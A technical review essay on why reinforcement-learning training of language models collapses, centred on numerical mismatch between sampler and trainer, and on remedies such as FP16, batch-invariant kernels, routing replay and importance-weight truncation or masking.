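Researchers have proposed more explanations for failures in tool-use runs, like those of Liu and colleagues, than for failures in any other kind of run. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) identifies the core mechanism as "lazy likelihood displacement", in which correct responses lose probability, or barely gain any, even though training is supposed to reinforce them. It also cites a rival explanation, that the collapse comes from unlikely wrong answers with huge importance weights.

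*Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO crashed abruptly on two multi-turn tasks, one of them a simulated online shop. Several modifications, including removing the KL penalty, did not prevent the crashes. The paper attributes them to noisy advantage estimates, because GRPO gives every turn of an episode the same advantage, whether or not the turn helped. GRPO was designed to work without a value model, but the paper's remedy is to use PPO with one that evaluates whole turns.

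*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces a collapse in Qwen3 mainly to inconsistent formatting. The model had first learned from examples that contained only tool calls, but the prompts used in reinforcement learning had extra markers for a reasoning section. Someone looking only at the reward curve could easily mistake this for a failure of the algorithm.

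Each of these diagnoses may be right about the runs that prompted it. Most of the proposed fixes change several things at once, such as the size of the updates, the tokens that contribute to them and the data the model sees next, so a successful fix is weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it. Mismatch is easier to isolate because engineers can in principle remove it without changing the rest of the algorithm.

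## The view that sampler and trainer must match exactly

The derivation of REINFORCE assumes that the policy that generates the text is also the policy whose gradient is computed. One group of researchers argues that ordinary zero-lag runs have never met this condition, because the sampler and the trainer compute different probabilities from the same weights. They consider this mismatch a main cause of collapse and think engineers should remove it instead of designing algorithms to tolerate it.

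The gaps between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities are small, but large relative to the change from a single update. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. For tokens of equal entropy, the median gap was 65% to 96% of the median change from one optimiser step. A ratio that compares the sampler's old probability with the trainer's new one can therefore contain almost as much numerical error as change from training.

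The gaps between sampler and trainer are also biased in one direction, because the sampler chooses the tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that during normal training this bias was only 7% to 10% of the average gap, but it accumulates while the rest partly cancels. Over long responses, the total gap was typically three times as large as in a control where neither program had chosen the tokens, and at the onset of collapse it was 12.5 times as large.

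### Sources of numerical mismatch

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, but it doesn't explain why the order varies. Thinking Machines point out that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data produces identical bits every time, so hardware randomness isn't the main reason.

The batch, the set of requests that the sampler processes together, does vary. GPUs run small programs called *kernels*, and inference engines choose kernels and their settings to suit the batch. For example, the attention kernel may split a long text into few or many pieces, then add up one partial sum per piece. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the SGLang engine and always took the most likely token, so token selection was not random. Changing only the load on the engine changed the final answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The trainer's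 batches differ from the sampler's, and the trainer processes a whole response at once instead of extending it token by token.

Zhu and colleagues consider parallelism the main source of the mismatch. Large models run on many GPUs, each computing part of a sum. In their experiments the sampler split each weight matrix over four GPUs and the trainer over two, so the partial sums contained different terms. Fixing the order of addition within each GPU doesn't solve this. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote kernels that add in the same tree-shaped order within and across GPUs (*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*).

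The number format determines how much each of these differences matters. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Two programs that both use BF16 can still round at different points. Suppose an intermediate result is 1.0035 and the next operation multiplies it by 3. A program that rounds this to 1 before multiplying gets 3, while one that keeps it in 32 bits gets 3.0105, which rounds to 3.0156.

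In a mixture-of-experts model, small rounding errors can cause large differences between the sampler and the trainer. The router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores, so when two scores are close, a rounding error can swap one expert for another and give the later layers quite different inputs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gaps between sampler and trainer stayed near zero in a dense model, as expected from rounding error. The mixture-of-experts model also had many small gaps, but it had a long tail of very large ones, which grew heavier as the sampler and trainer chose different experts at more layers.

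### The VeXact experiments

If mismatch causes collapse, removing it should prevent collapse without any change to the learning algorithm. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests this with a sampler called VeXact. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer, with a fixed order of addition regardless of the batch, so every token gets the same probability in both programs, down to the last bit.

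The first experiments used REINFORCE because it makes only one update per batch and has no clipping that might hide the effect. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on mathematical problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM, an ordinary sampler, the run improved until about step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model with no experts, was also far more stable with VeXact, so routing errors can't be the whole explanation.

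Other teams have found the same with their own software. When Zhu and colleagues trained with ordinary software, the AIME 2024 score fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300, while the run with their matched system, Unimatch, kept improving. When Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 between steps 299 and 500 with ordinary software, while the matched run reached 0.843 by step 600.

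An experiment in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) makes it unlikely that matched software is more stable for some reason other than the match, such as more accurate arithmetic. The sampler and trainer could each run in a compiled mode, which merges operations and keeps more intermediate results in 32 bits, or in an "eager" mode, which rounds between operations. Training was stable when both were compiled and when both were eager, but it collapsed in both mixed cases. With an eager trainer, switching the sampler from compiled to eager made training stable, even though it made the sampler's arithmetic less precise.

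Together these results are strong evidence that mismatch can cause collapse, much stronger than the hardware swap in the study by Liu, Li and colleagues. They don't show how often mismatch causes collapse elsewhere, because the runs used mathematical problems and models of at most 30 billion parameters, and several teams chose a small model and dataset already known to collapse in BF16.

### Why both versions of the GRPO ratio fail

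GRPO's importance ratio uses the old probability of each token, which can come from two places. With *recomputation*, the trainer evaluates the finished response again using the old weights. With *bypass*, the trainer uses the probabilities that the sampler recorded. For the token in the earlier example, recomputation gives the lag factor alone, 1.125, and bypass gives the full ratio, 1.08.

The VeXact study compared both methods on Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per batch. The matched VeXact run kept a training reward of about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. With bypass, the reward fell to about 0.4 but no further. VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds, on a second dataset, and on a small Llama model.

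Recomputing the old probabilities with the trainer fails because the resulting ratio leaves out the sampler. The ratio starts at exactly 1 for every token, however much the sampler and trainer differ, so the update treats the sampler's text as the trainer's own. The effect showed up when each token's change in ratio was multiplied by its advantage. The average stayed near zero with the sampler's old probabilities. With the trainer's old probabilities, the values for tokens from better and worse answers moved apart, and the shift was larger for the worse ones. The usual KL estimates were computed from the same ratio, so they also left out the mismatch and looked normal for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

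Bypass puts the correct probability in the denominator, so its failure is more surprising. The team attributes the failure to the gradient still being computed in the trainer. Because of quirks in the trainer's arithmetic, an update can raise a token's probability there without raising it in the sampler, which generates the next batch. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related "deployment gap", in which developers optimise the trainer's version of the model but evaluate and release the sampler's. A correction that only reweights the training data can't close this gap.

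To test the explanation, the VeXact team checked after each update whether the probability of each token in old responses had moved in the direction of its advantage. Over the first ten steps of a Qwen3-1.7B run, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way with the ordinary sampler, and none did with VeXact. The zero is hard to reconcile with how neural networks normally behave, since an update that raises the probability of one good token can lower that of another through the shared weights, even when the sampler and trainer match exactly. The difference between the two runs supports the explanation, but ten steps of one small model aren't enough to show that these reversals caused the later collapse.

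### Collapse from a few bad tokens

Averaging the mismatch over all tokens may hide the ones that matter most. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports an "entropy explosion" while training a model to answer questions about images, and traces it to sequences in which only a few tokens, or even one, had a severe mismatch. The sampler might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer only 0.01, while the other tokens in the sequence differed by about 0.001. The sampler had then chosen a token that the trainer's policy would almost never choose, and the text that followed often became garbled. Training on garbled text made the model more likely to produce it.

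The team tried two importance-sampling corrections, but they delayed the explosion by only a few steps. This may be because reweighting mainly affects the bad token itself, whose ratio of 0.01/0.4 shrinks its gradient to a fortieth. The tokens after it may have ratios near 1 and keep their full weight, because both programs now condition on the same bad text. Averaging the log-ratios over the sequence doesn't help either, because one such token in a 1,000-token response moves the average by less than 0.004.

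Meituan instead discarded every sequence in which any token's two probabilities differed by more than a fixed threshold, along with sequences of unusually high entropy, and training stayed stable. Because the team used both filters, the result doesn't isolate the effect of mismatch. The number of bad tokens also rose together with entropy and gradient size, so it's uncertain which rose first. Still, a sampler that matched the trainer exactly could not have produced these tokens through numerical error.

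### Training in FP16

Qi and colleagues propose the simplest remedy, changing the number format from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision, so the next number after 1 is about 1.001 and rounding is eight times finer. The sampler and trainer still add numbers in different orders, but the errors are much smaller. Measured over whole responses, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller than in BF16.

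FP16 is more precise than BF16 but covers a smaller range. Its largest number is about 65,500, compared with about $3.4\times10^{38}$ in BF16, and very small gradients can round to zero. Trainers handle small gradients by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then dividing them by the same factor. BF16 became the standard for pretraining because its wider range avoids these problems. Qi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs less range because pretraining has already settled the scale of the model's numbers, though they accept that very large models might overflow.

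Their main test used 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Because the model could already solve each problem sometimes, a sound algorithm should eventually train it to solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before its performance degraded. In FP16, training reached almost 100%, and the algorithms the team compared performed almost identically. This suggests that much of the difference between them in BF16 came from how well they tolerated mismatch.

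The benefit of higher precision doesn't seem to come from making the model better at mathematics. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32, the 32-bit format. When the team kept the trainer in BF16 and moved only the sampler to FP32, the run was fully stable, so the trainer's coarse rounding was tolerable by itself, at least for this model. Marek and Ryabinin note, however, that some mismatch remains with FP16.

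### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

An exact match requires *batch-invariant kernels*, which add up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. They can be slow because engines vary that order to keep the GPU busy. In one *LLM-42* (2026) test, a single request that needed deterministic output forced the whole batch onto batch-invariant kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* also criticizes the need to maintain a second set of kernels. Zhu and colleagues found that forcing sampler and trainer to add in one agreed order could reduce training throughput by up to 91%.

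The sampler and trainer can't always add numbers in the same order. For example, a trainer may divide a long response among GPUs according to its final length, which isn't known while the sampler is still generating it. Unimatch lets each program keep its own layout by removing the sums whose order matters. Where possible, each GPU computes complete outputs, so there are no partial sums to add. Elsewhere, the software converts partial sums to integers, which give the same total in any order.

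Xin and colleagues took another route with their system, Detent. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the trouble comes from the engine switching between them. Detent fixes the few settings through which the batch affects that choice, after tuning them for the expected workload. These newer systems have made the objection about speed much weaker:

| Method | Exact match with the trainer | Reported cost against ordinary software |
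|---|---|---|
| FP16 in both programs | No | No loss of speed |
| FP32 sampler, BF16 trainer | No | Sampling nearly three times slower |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Not by themselves | 1.67 to 10.3 times the latency per token |
| Detent | Yes | 1.18 times the time per token in a GRPO run |
| Unimatch | Yes | 0.98 to 1.04 times the time per step |

Correcting for mismatch also takes time. Zhu and colleagues measured algorithmic corrections that lengthened each step by up to 47%, so matching may now be the faster option. But the figures for Detent and Unimatch come from their own developers, who tested them on models of at most 70 and 35 billion parameters respectively, and Detent slows down if the traffic differs from what it was tuned for.

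DeepSeek has adopted batch-invariant kernels on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a set meant to keep pretraining, later training and inference bit-for-bit identical. It includes two attention kernels, one for when the GPU is full and one for the last, partly filled round of work, and both add numbers in the same order. The paper calls the remaining overhead during text generation "negligible". It gives debugging, stability analysis and consistent behaviour after training as reasons for using the kernels, so their adoption is better evidence that exact matching is practical than that stable training requires it.

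### Whether the match has to be exact

Ke and colleagues provide the best evidence that sampler and trainer need not match exactly. They left the sampler unchanged and altered only where the trainer rounds, in three parts of the network. The most important part was the rotary position embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text. Keeping its intermediate results in 32 bits prevented collapse in all four models they tested and added only 0.9% to 2.0% to the trainer's computing time. Yet at fixed weights, this change reduced the KL divergence between sampler and trainer by only 22%, 3% and 9% in the three models they measured. A fully matched system was also stable.

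*Every Attention Matters* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning became more stable as the developers aligned one module after another. If removing 3% of the divergence can prevent a collapse, the average size of the mismatch is a poor predictor of collapse. The kind of error seems to matter as well, perhaps because some errors push the weights in a consistent direction. Ke and colleagues found that rounding errors in these parts of the network have an unusually regular structure, but they don't show that this structure caused the collapses.

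Another objection comes from the VeXact study, which tested whether corrections to the algorithm could rescue GRPO with the ordinary sampler. The best combination capped each token's correction weight at 2 and rejected whole responses whose accumulated mismatch passed a threshold. Its reward stayed close to that of the run with matched sampler and trainer. Rejection worked better when the measure included only the mismatch than when it also included changes in the policy since sampling.

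The VeXact paper responds that such corrections discard useful data, and that their thresholds can't be evaluated without a matched run for comparison. The first point is a real drawback, but the second is mainly an argument for using VeXact as a diagnostic tool. A more serious limitation is that the test used a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model, which lacks the large routing errors of a mixture-of-experts model. When Zhu and colleagues added truncation alone to their Qwen3-30B-A3B run, it still collapsed. It is unclear whether the full combination would have prevented the collapse, so corrections have matched the exact approach only where the problem is relatively mild.

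Zhang and colleagues stabilized a run by lowering the learning rate, leaving the sampler and trainer programs as they were. The VeXact runs became stable when the two programs were matched, with the algorithm unchanged. Both results make sense if collapse requires both a mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it, because removing either would prevent collapse. Mismatch would then be a real cause, but engineers would not have to eliminate it.

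Matching also doesn't remove policy lag, because identical kernels give identical probabilities only when the weights are identical. A little lag seems harmless once the numerical error is gone, since VeXact's GRPO runs made four updates per batch and stayed stable. Asynchronous training is harder because its rollouts can mix several versions of the model. To get fully on-policy data, a team would have to stop updating until every rollout had finished, which could leave much of its hardware idle during long agentic tasks.

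## The view that the mismatch should be corrected and bounded

Exact matching does not remove policy lag, so some researchers conclude that the algorithm itself should handle the gap between the two policies, whether it comes from rounding or lag. They *correct* for the gap by weighting each token by its importance ratio, and they *bound* it by limiting or discarding updates when the ratio is too far from 1. The Qwen team's study by Zheng and colleagues argues most explicitly for this approach.

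### From whole responses to single tokens

The argument starts from the expected reward of a whole response. The sampler writes the responses, so an exact formula has to weight each one by how much more likely the current policy is to write it. Let $w_t=\pi_\theta(y_t)/\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ be the full ratio of token $t$, the mismatch factor times the lag factor. The exact gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu_{\text{old}}}\Big[\Big(\prod_{j}w_j\Big)R(y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\Big]$$

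This is useless in practice for long responses, because the product varies over too many orders of magnitude. Zheng and colleagues replace it with a token-level surrogate, in which each token keeps only its own ratio:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\Big]$$

The surrogate leaves out the ratios of earlier tokens, which would account for how likely the current policy is to reach this point in the text. It also leaves out the ratios of later tokens, which would account for how likely the policy is to continue to the ending that the checker scored. When the two policies are the same, every ratio is 1 and the two formulas are identical.

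Close to that point, the surrogate is a first-order approximation. If each ratio is $w_t=1+d_t$, their product is 1, plus the sum of all the $d_t$, plus terms that multiply two or more of the $d_t$ together. When the $d_t$ are small, those last terms are much smaller, and dropping them before differentiating gives exactly the surrogate. For two tokens with ratios of 1.1, the true product is 1.21 and the approximation is 1.20. In the earlier example of 10,000 tokens that each differ by 0.1%, the true product is about 22,000 and the approximation is 11.

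So the approximation can fail badly even when no single token's ratio is far from 1. It also requires both mismatch and lag to be small, since each ratio is the product of the two factors. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding and updates can both change which experts are used, and this can disturb either factor.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact error. The true change in expected reward equals the first-order estimate minus

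$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(w_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}w_j\Big)\Big]$$

Each term multiplies one token's deviation by the combined deviation of everything after it. The paper also bounds this error by $2T(T-1)D^2$ for rewards between 0 and 1, where $T$ is the response length and $D$ is the largest *total variation* at any position (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities). With 1,000 tokens and $D=0.001$, the bound is about 2, although expected reward can't change by more than 1. The theory explains why smaller gaps are better, but it doesn't establish how small the gap must be for responses of realistic length.

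### The Qwen experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested the argument with a deliberately simple algorithm called MiniRL. It is REINFORCE with the group's average reward as the baseline and the full ratio $w_t$, capped at 5, as each token's weight. PPO's clipping rule applies only to the lag factor. MiniRL does not divide by response length or standard deviation.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on worked solutions and then trained it on 4,096 mathematical problems. They deliberately made the mismatch large by running the sampler in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and the trainer in BF16. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that the mismatch from this combination grows with the size of the mixture-of-experts model. Each update used 1,024 rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens and took five or six GPU-hours, and the whole study took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

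With one update per batch, the lag factor is 1 and the weights correct only for mismatch. MiniRL had the best scores and the most stable training. Removing the correction caused training to collapse rapidly, with a sharp fall in entropy. Dividing by response length, which biases the gradient, lowered the scores but left training stable, so a biased gradient doesn't always cause collapse.

Removing the weights changes only one part of the algorithm, so this is strong evidence that the correction was needed in this setup. It complements the VeXact experiments, which saved a run by removing the mismatch, because here weighting the tokens was enough even though the mismatch remained.

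The team then let lag in by sampling 2, 4 or 8 times as many rollouts and splitting them into as many updates. Correction alone was no longer enough. Training needed clipping and also *routing replay*, which makes the trainer reuse an earlier choice of experts instead of letting the router choose again. Zheng and colleagues compare two forms:

- *Vanilla routing replay* (R2) reuses the experts that the trainer itself chose with the old weights. It keeps the lag factor from jumping when an update changes the routing.
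- *Rollout routing replay* (R3) reuses the experts that the sampler chose while writing the response. It reduces both mismatch and lag.

At two and four updates per batch, leaving out either clipping or replay led to early collapse. R2 worked better than R3 at two updates, but R3 worked better at four and eight, where R2 could not keep training stable.

The drawback of both forms is that a model with fixed experts isn't quite the model that developers will later use. R3 changes the policy in every update, while R2 leaves it unchanged in the first update of each batch, when the trainer's old and current choices are the same. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the reversal. The first update is half of all updates when there are two per batch and an eighth when there are eight, so R2's advantage shrinks as lag grows. They did not test this explanation separately.

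Once training was stable, runs with and without lag reached similar peaks. Three versions of a smaller model, each fine-tuned on solutions from a different frontier model, also ended at comparable scores. The team concludes that stability matters more than the starting point. However, these results provide little evidence about reusing data, because every run used each rollout for exactly one update. The extra lag reduced waiting time but not the number of rollouts per update.

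### Whether routing replay helps without lag

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced R3 in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They ran about 20 million tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B through both sampler and trainer. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Replaying the sampler's choices in the trainer reduced the KL divergence between sampler and trainer from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense Qwen3-8B. The trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn. Replay made each training step 3.45% slower.

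The two teams disagree about the value of R3 when lag is zero. Ma and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch. Plain GRPO crashed at step 60, and GRPO with truncated importance weights crashed at step 105. GRPO with R3 completed all 180 steps, and its best average over four mathematics benchmarks was 71.8%, compared with 66.2% for GRPO with truncated weights. Zheng and colleagues found that R3 reduced the mismatch at zero lag but brought no gain. Their run with R3 but no importance correction collapsed quickly.

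Some of this disagreement comes from different baselines. When Ma and colleagues started from the base model, truncated weights alone kept the run stable, and adding R3 left the best average at 69.2%. This agrees with the result from Zheng and colleagues, who also added R3 to an already stable run. The remaining conflict is over R3 without any correction, where training lasted 180 steps in one study and failed early in the other.

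Zheng and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the other team's runs were short, and its sampler used BF16 instead of FP8. The second is more convincing, because a short run could miss a late collapse, but the one Zheng and colleagues saw was rapid. Replay makes both programs use the same experts, but the experts' outputs still differ if one program computes in 8 bits and the other in 16. R3 may therefore be enough only when routing, rather than coarse rounding, causes most of the mismatch. Nobody has tested this by running both number formats in otherwise identical conditions.

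Other evidence supports replay but doesn't isolate the zero-lag case. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important stability change specific to mixture-of-experts models. ZAYA1-8B sends each token to a single expert per layer, so a wrong choice replaces the expert's whole contribution. Ma and colleagues also report that freezing the router did not prevent collapse, which suggests that the problem comes more from inconsistent choices of expert than from what the router learns.

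Replay is harder to combine with asynchronous generation. If the weights change halfway through a response, the sampler usually reprocesses the first half with the new weights before continuing, which can change the experts chosen for that half. The trainer then needs both sets of choices, because the sampler wrote the first half using the old ones and wrote the second half from a context processed with the new ones. Ma and colleagues describe ways around this, such as training on the two halves separately, but these require extra computation, complicate the sampler or leave it using stale internal results. *PR2* (2026) raises the related problem that recorded routes go out of date as the weights change, and tries to predict how the router will change.

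### Truncating and masking the weights

Li and Liu (2025) show that exact importance weights for whole responses remove bias, but that their variance can grow exponentially with response length. Weights for single tokens have much lower variance, though a few extreme ones can still dominate a batch.

Suppose one token in 1,000 has a weight of 101 and the others have 0.9. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight, which drives the noise in the gradient, is 11. Capping weights at 2 cuts the average square to 0.8. It also lowers the average weight to 0.9, and the entire reduction comes from tokens to which the trainer assigns a higher probability than the sampler did. Every method below accepts some bias in exchange for less noise.

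The methods differ most on unlikely tokens. For example, the sampler might give a token a probability of 0.01, while the trainer gives it 0.06 with the same weights and 0.066 after a few updates. The token's mismatch factor is then 6, its lag factor is 1.1 and its full ratio is 6.6. The table shows how strongly each rule, with typical settings, weights the token's gradient if the token has a positive advantage and all other ratios in its 1,000-token response are 1.

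| Method | Rule | Weight on the token | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with recomputation | Clip on the lag factor | 1.1 | Any correction for mismatch |
| Exact token weight | Use the full ratio | 6.6 | Protection from extreme weights |
| Truncated importance sampling | Cap the mismatch factor at 2 | 2.2 | Part of the correct weight |
| IcePop | Drop tokens with a mismatch factor outside 0.5 to 5 | 0 | All learning from those tokens |
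| Sequence masking, product | Drop responses whose multiplied mismatch factors fall outside 0.5 to 2 | 0 for all 1,000 tokens | Most long responses |
| Sequence masking, average | Drop responses whose average log-ratio is too large | Not dropped | Protection from single bad tokens |
| GSPO | Give all tokens the response's average lag ratio | 1.0001 | Differences between tokens, and any correction for mismatch |
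| CISPO | Cap the lag factor but never drop a token | 1.1 | A firm limit on policy change |
| DPPO | Drop tokens whose probability has moved more than 0.15 | 6.6 | Protection from large ratios on rare tokens |
| Calibrated importance sampling | Cap the mismatch factor more tightly for confident tokens | 3.5 | Part of the correct weight, spread more evenly |

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, the simplest of these corrections, for this mismatch. The evidence for it is mixed. It delayed the crash in one of Ma and colleagues' two zero-lag comparisons and prevented it in the other, but Qi and colleagues found that adding a cap of 3 made two algorithms collapse sooner. They suspect that the cap mostly weakens the signal from unlikely tokens, as it does in the table.

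IcePop, which the Ling team developed for mixture-of-experts models, drops tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the trainer and the inference engine. This makes sense if a large disagreement means the ratio of the two probabilities is unreliable, but it discards useful data if the trainer's probability is correct and the token deserves more weight.

Masking whole responses also removes the text that follows a bad token, which token weights leave unchanged. But length is a problem for masks based on the product of the ratios. Yu and colleagues, who proposed calibrated importance sampling, found that such a mask rejected 95% of responses that were only about 300 tokens long. Liu and colleagues offer a version that uses the geometric mean of the ratios, which doesn't grow with length, and report that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted it. The training library Swift documents a related mask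 that drops a response only if its divergence passes a threshold and its advantage is negative. A mask that averages over tokens can still miss single bad tokens like those in Meituan's runs, which is why it keeps the example response.

GSPO, an earlier algorithm from the Qwen team, also averages over the response, but uses the result for both clipping and weighting. A ratio averaged over 1,000 tokens stays close to 1, so the clipping limits are typically 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. Averaging smooths out noisy token ratios but doesn't remove the cause of the noise. In Ma and colleagues' runs with eight updates per batch, GRPO crashed at step 120 while GSPO stayed stable. But in another experiment, with four updates per batch and a model fine-tuned on long reasoning, GSPO crashed at step 90 while GRPO with R3 remained stable.

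### Limiting changes in probability instead of ratios

PPO's clipping rule is also a way to bound the gap, but Qi and colleagues argue that it limits the wrong quantity. The rule is so strict with rare tokens that it stops the gradient when a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, although this moves only about 1% of the total probability. Yet it allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 19%.

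The tokens that clipping blocks can matter for reasoning. In a Qwen3-4B run, the most frequently blocked tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". CISPO, introduced by MiniMax, caps the weight but keeps every token's gradient. If the example token's lag factor had been 1.5, GRPO would have dropped the token and CISPO would have kept it with a weight of about 1.2. However, CISPO doesn't prevent a token's probability from moving further when it has already moved too far.

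Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, keeps PPO's one-sided rule but changes the test for how far the policy has moved. It drops a token if the policy has moved too far from the sampler's policy and the update would push it further. The simplest version measures this distance using only the sampled token's probability, and it performed about as well as a version that used the 20 most likely tokens.

They compared the methods on the 1,460 solvable problems from the earlier FP16 study, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model in BF16 and four updates per batch. DPPO kept the mismatch low and reached nearly perfect reward. Importance weighting without a mask collapsed, with or without a cap, and so did MiniRL. DPPO's stability depended on measuring change from the sampler's recorded probabilities. When they switched a stable version to probabilities recomputed by the trainer, it collapsed too.

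This result conflicts less than it appears to with the Qwen study, where MiniRL uses recomputed probabilities for its clipping. MiniRL with clipping alone also collapsed in Zheng and colleagues' runs with lag. Routing replay prevented the collapse, but a dense 1.5-billion-parameter model cannot use it. The Qwen updates also averaged over 1,024 rollouts, against 128 in the smaller test, so their gradients were probably much less noisy. The DPPO result is still good evidence against measuring change from recomputed probabilities, and it agrees with the VeXact team's finding that recomputation hides the mismatch. Using the recorded probabilities also saves about a quarter of the training compute, by Qi and colleagues' estimate.

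Another experiment in the same paper tested which updates destabilise training. Starting from the unmasked algorithm, the team blocked only updates that lowered the probability of a token from a worse-than-average response when that probability was already at least 0.5 below the sampler's. At most 0.5% of updates met this condition, yet blocking them stabilised training. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not stabilise it. The team suggests that lowering the probability of tokens the model rates as likely damages its existing knowledge, but did not test this.

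DPPO also did well on larger models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with eight updates per batch, it scored higher on AIME without routing replay than GRPO and CISPO did with it, and replay improved DPPO further. So replay isn't necessary for stable mixture-of-experts training with lag, though the Qwen results alone would suggest it is.

DPPO still applies one threshold at every position, which *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out is a weakness. In the error formula above, a token's deviation matters only in combination with the tokens after it, so the last token contributes no error. A uniform threshold is therefore likely to be too loose at the start of a response or too strict at the end. M2PO, a method for much staler data, instead limits how widely the ratios spread across a batch.

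Zhang and colleagues object to all of these methods. They regard masks and clips as heuristics that suppress extreme samples without addressing the cause, and warn that these heuristics can themselves cause collapse in long runs. They instead propose the smaller learning rate described earlier. The two approaches are compatible, and DPPO's success suggests that the choice of mask matters a great deal.

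### Measuring mismatch in log-odds

The thresholds in the table are mostly conventions. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues tried to derive one from the statistics of the mismatch. They measure the gap between trainer and sampler in *log-odds*, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for a token and $q$ the sampler's at the same weights, the gap is

$$\varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad \frac pq=p+(1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$$

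The second formula shows why a fixed limit on the ratio treats tokens unequally. The example token, with $p=0.06$ and $q=0.01$, has $e^\varepsilon=6.3$ and a ratio of 6. A confident token with $p=0.99$ and $q=0.94$ has the same gap in log-odds but a ratio of only 1.05. Truncated importance sampling caps the first token's ratio but leaves the second's unchanged.

In measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of $\varepsilon$ changed by less than a factor of two between very uncertain and very confident tokens. The typical size of the log-ratio changed by a factor of about 320,000. A gap of a given size in log-odds is thus about equally unusual at any level of confidence, which makes it a reasonable place for a single threshold. Calibrated importance sampling caps $e^\varepsilon$ at $1+\lambda$, which is the same as replacing the ratio with

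$$\min\Big(\frac pq,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\Big)$$

With the default $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is 3.16 for the example token and 1.02 for the confident one. Small ratios need no cap, since a weight below 1 can't make the variance very large. In a trained model, tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of the weights. The method also sets a minimum cap for very confident tokens, because a lower cap would cut ratios that exceed it only through rounding errors in the stored probabilities.

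The team trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three random seeds for each method. The new method had the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks on all three models. On Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B it scored 34.8%, against 34.2% for IcePop, 31.4% for truncated importance sampling and 31.0% with no correction. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite it scored 37.2%, against 36.7% for the next best method, IcePop. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it scored 69.9%, against 69.2% for the next best, GSPO. Running both programs in FP16 without correction weights gave 31.0% on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the same as with no correction.

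These leads over the runner-up are small. The team tuned $\lambda$ on the first model but left the other methods at their default settings, which may account for some of the difference. The runs lasted only 87 updates, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens, and the uncorrected runs did not collapse. Because other runs failed only after hundreds of updates, these results are better evidence about accuracy than about long-term stability. Less than 1% of the tokens were stale, so the method's behaviour under substantial lag is also unknown.

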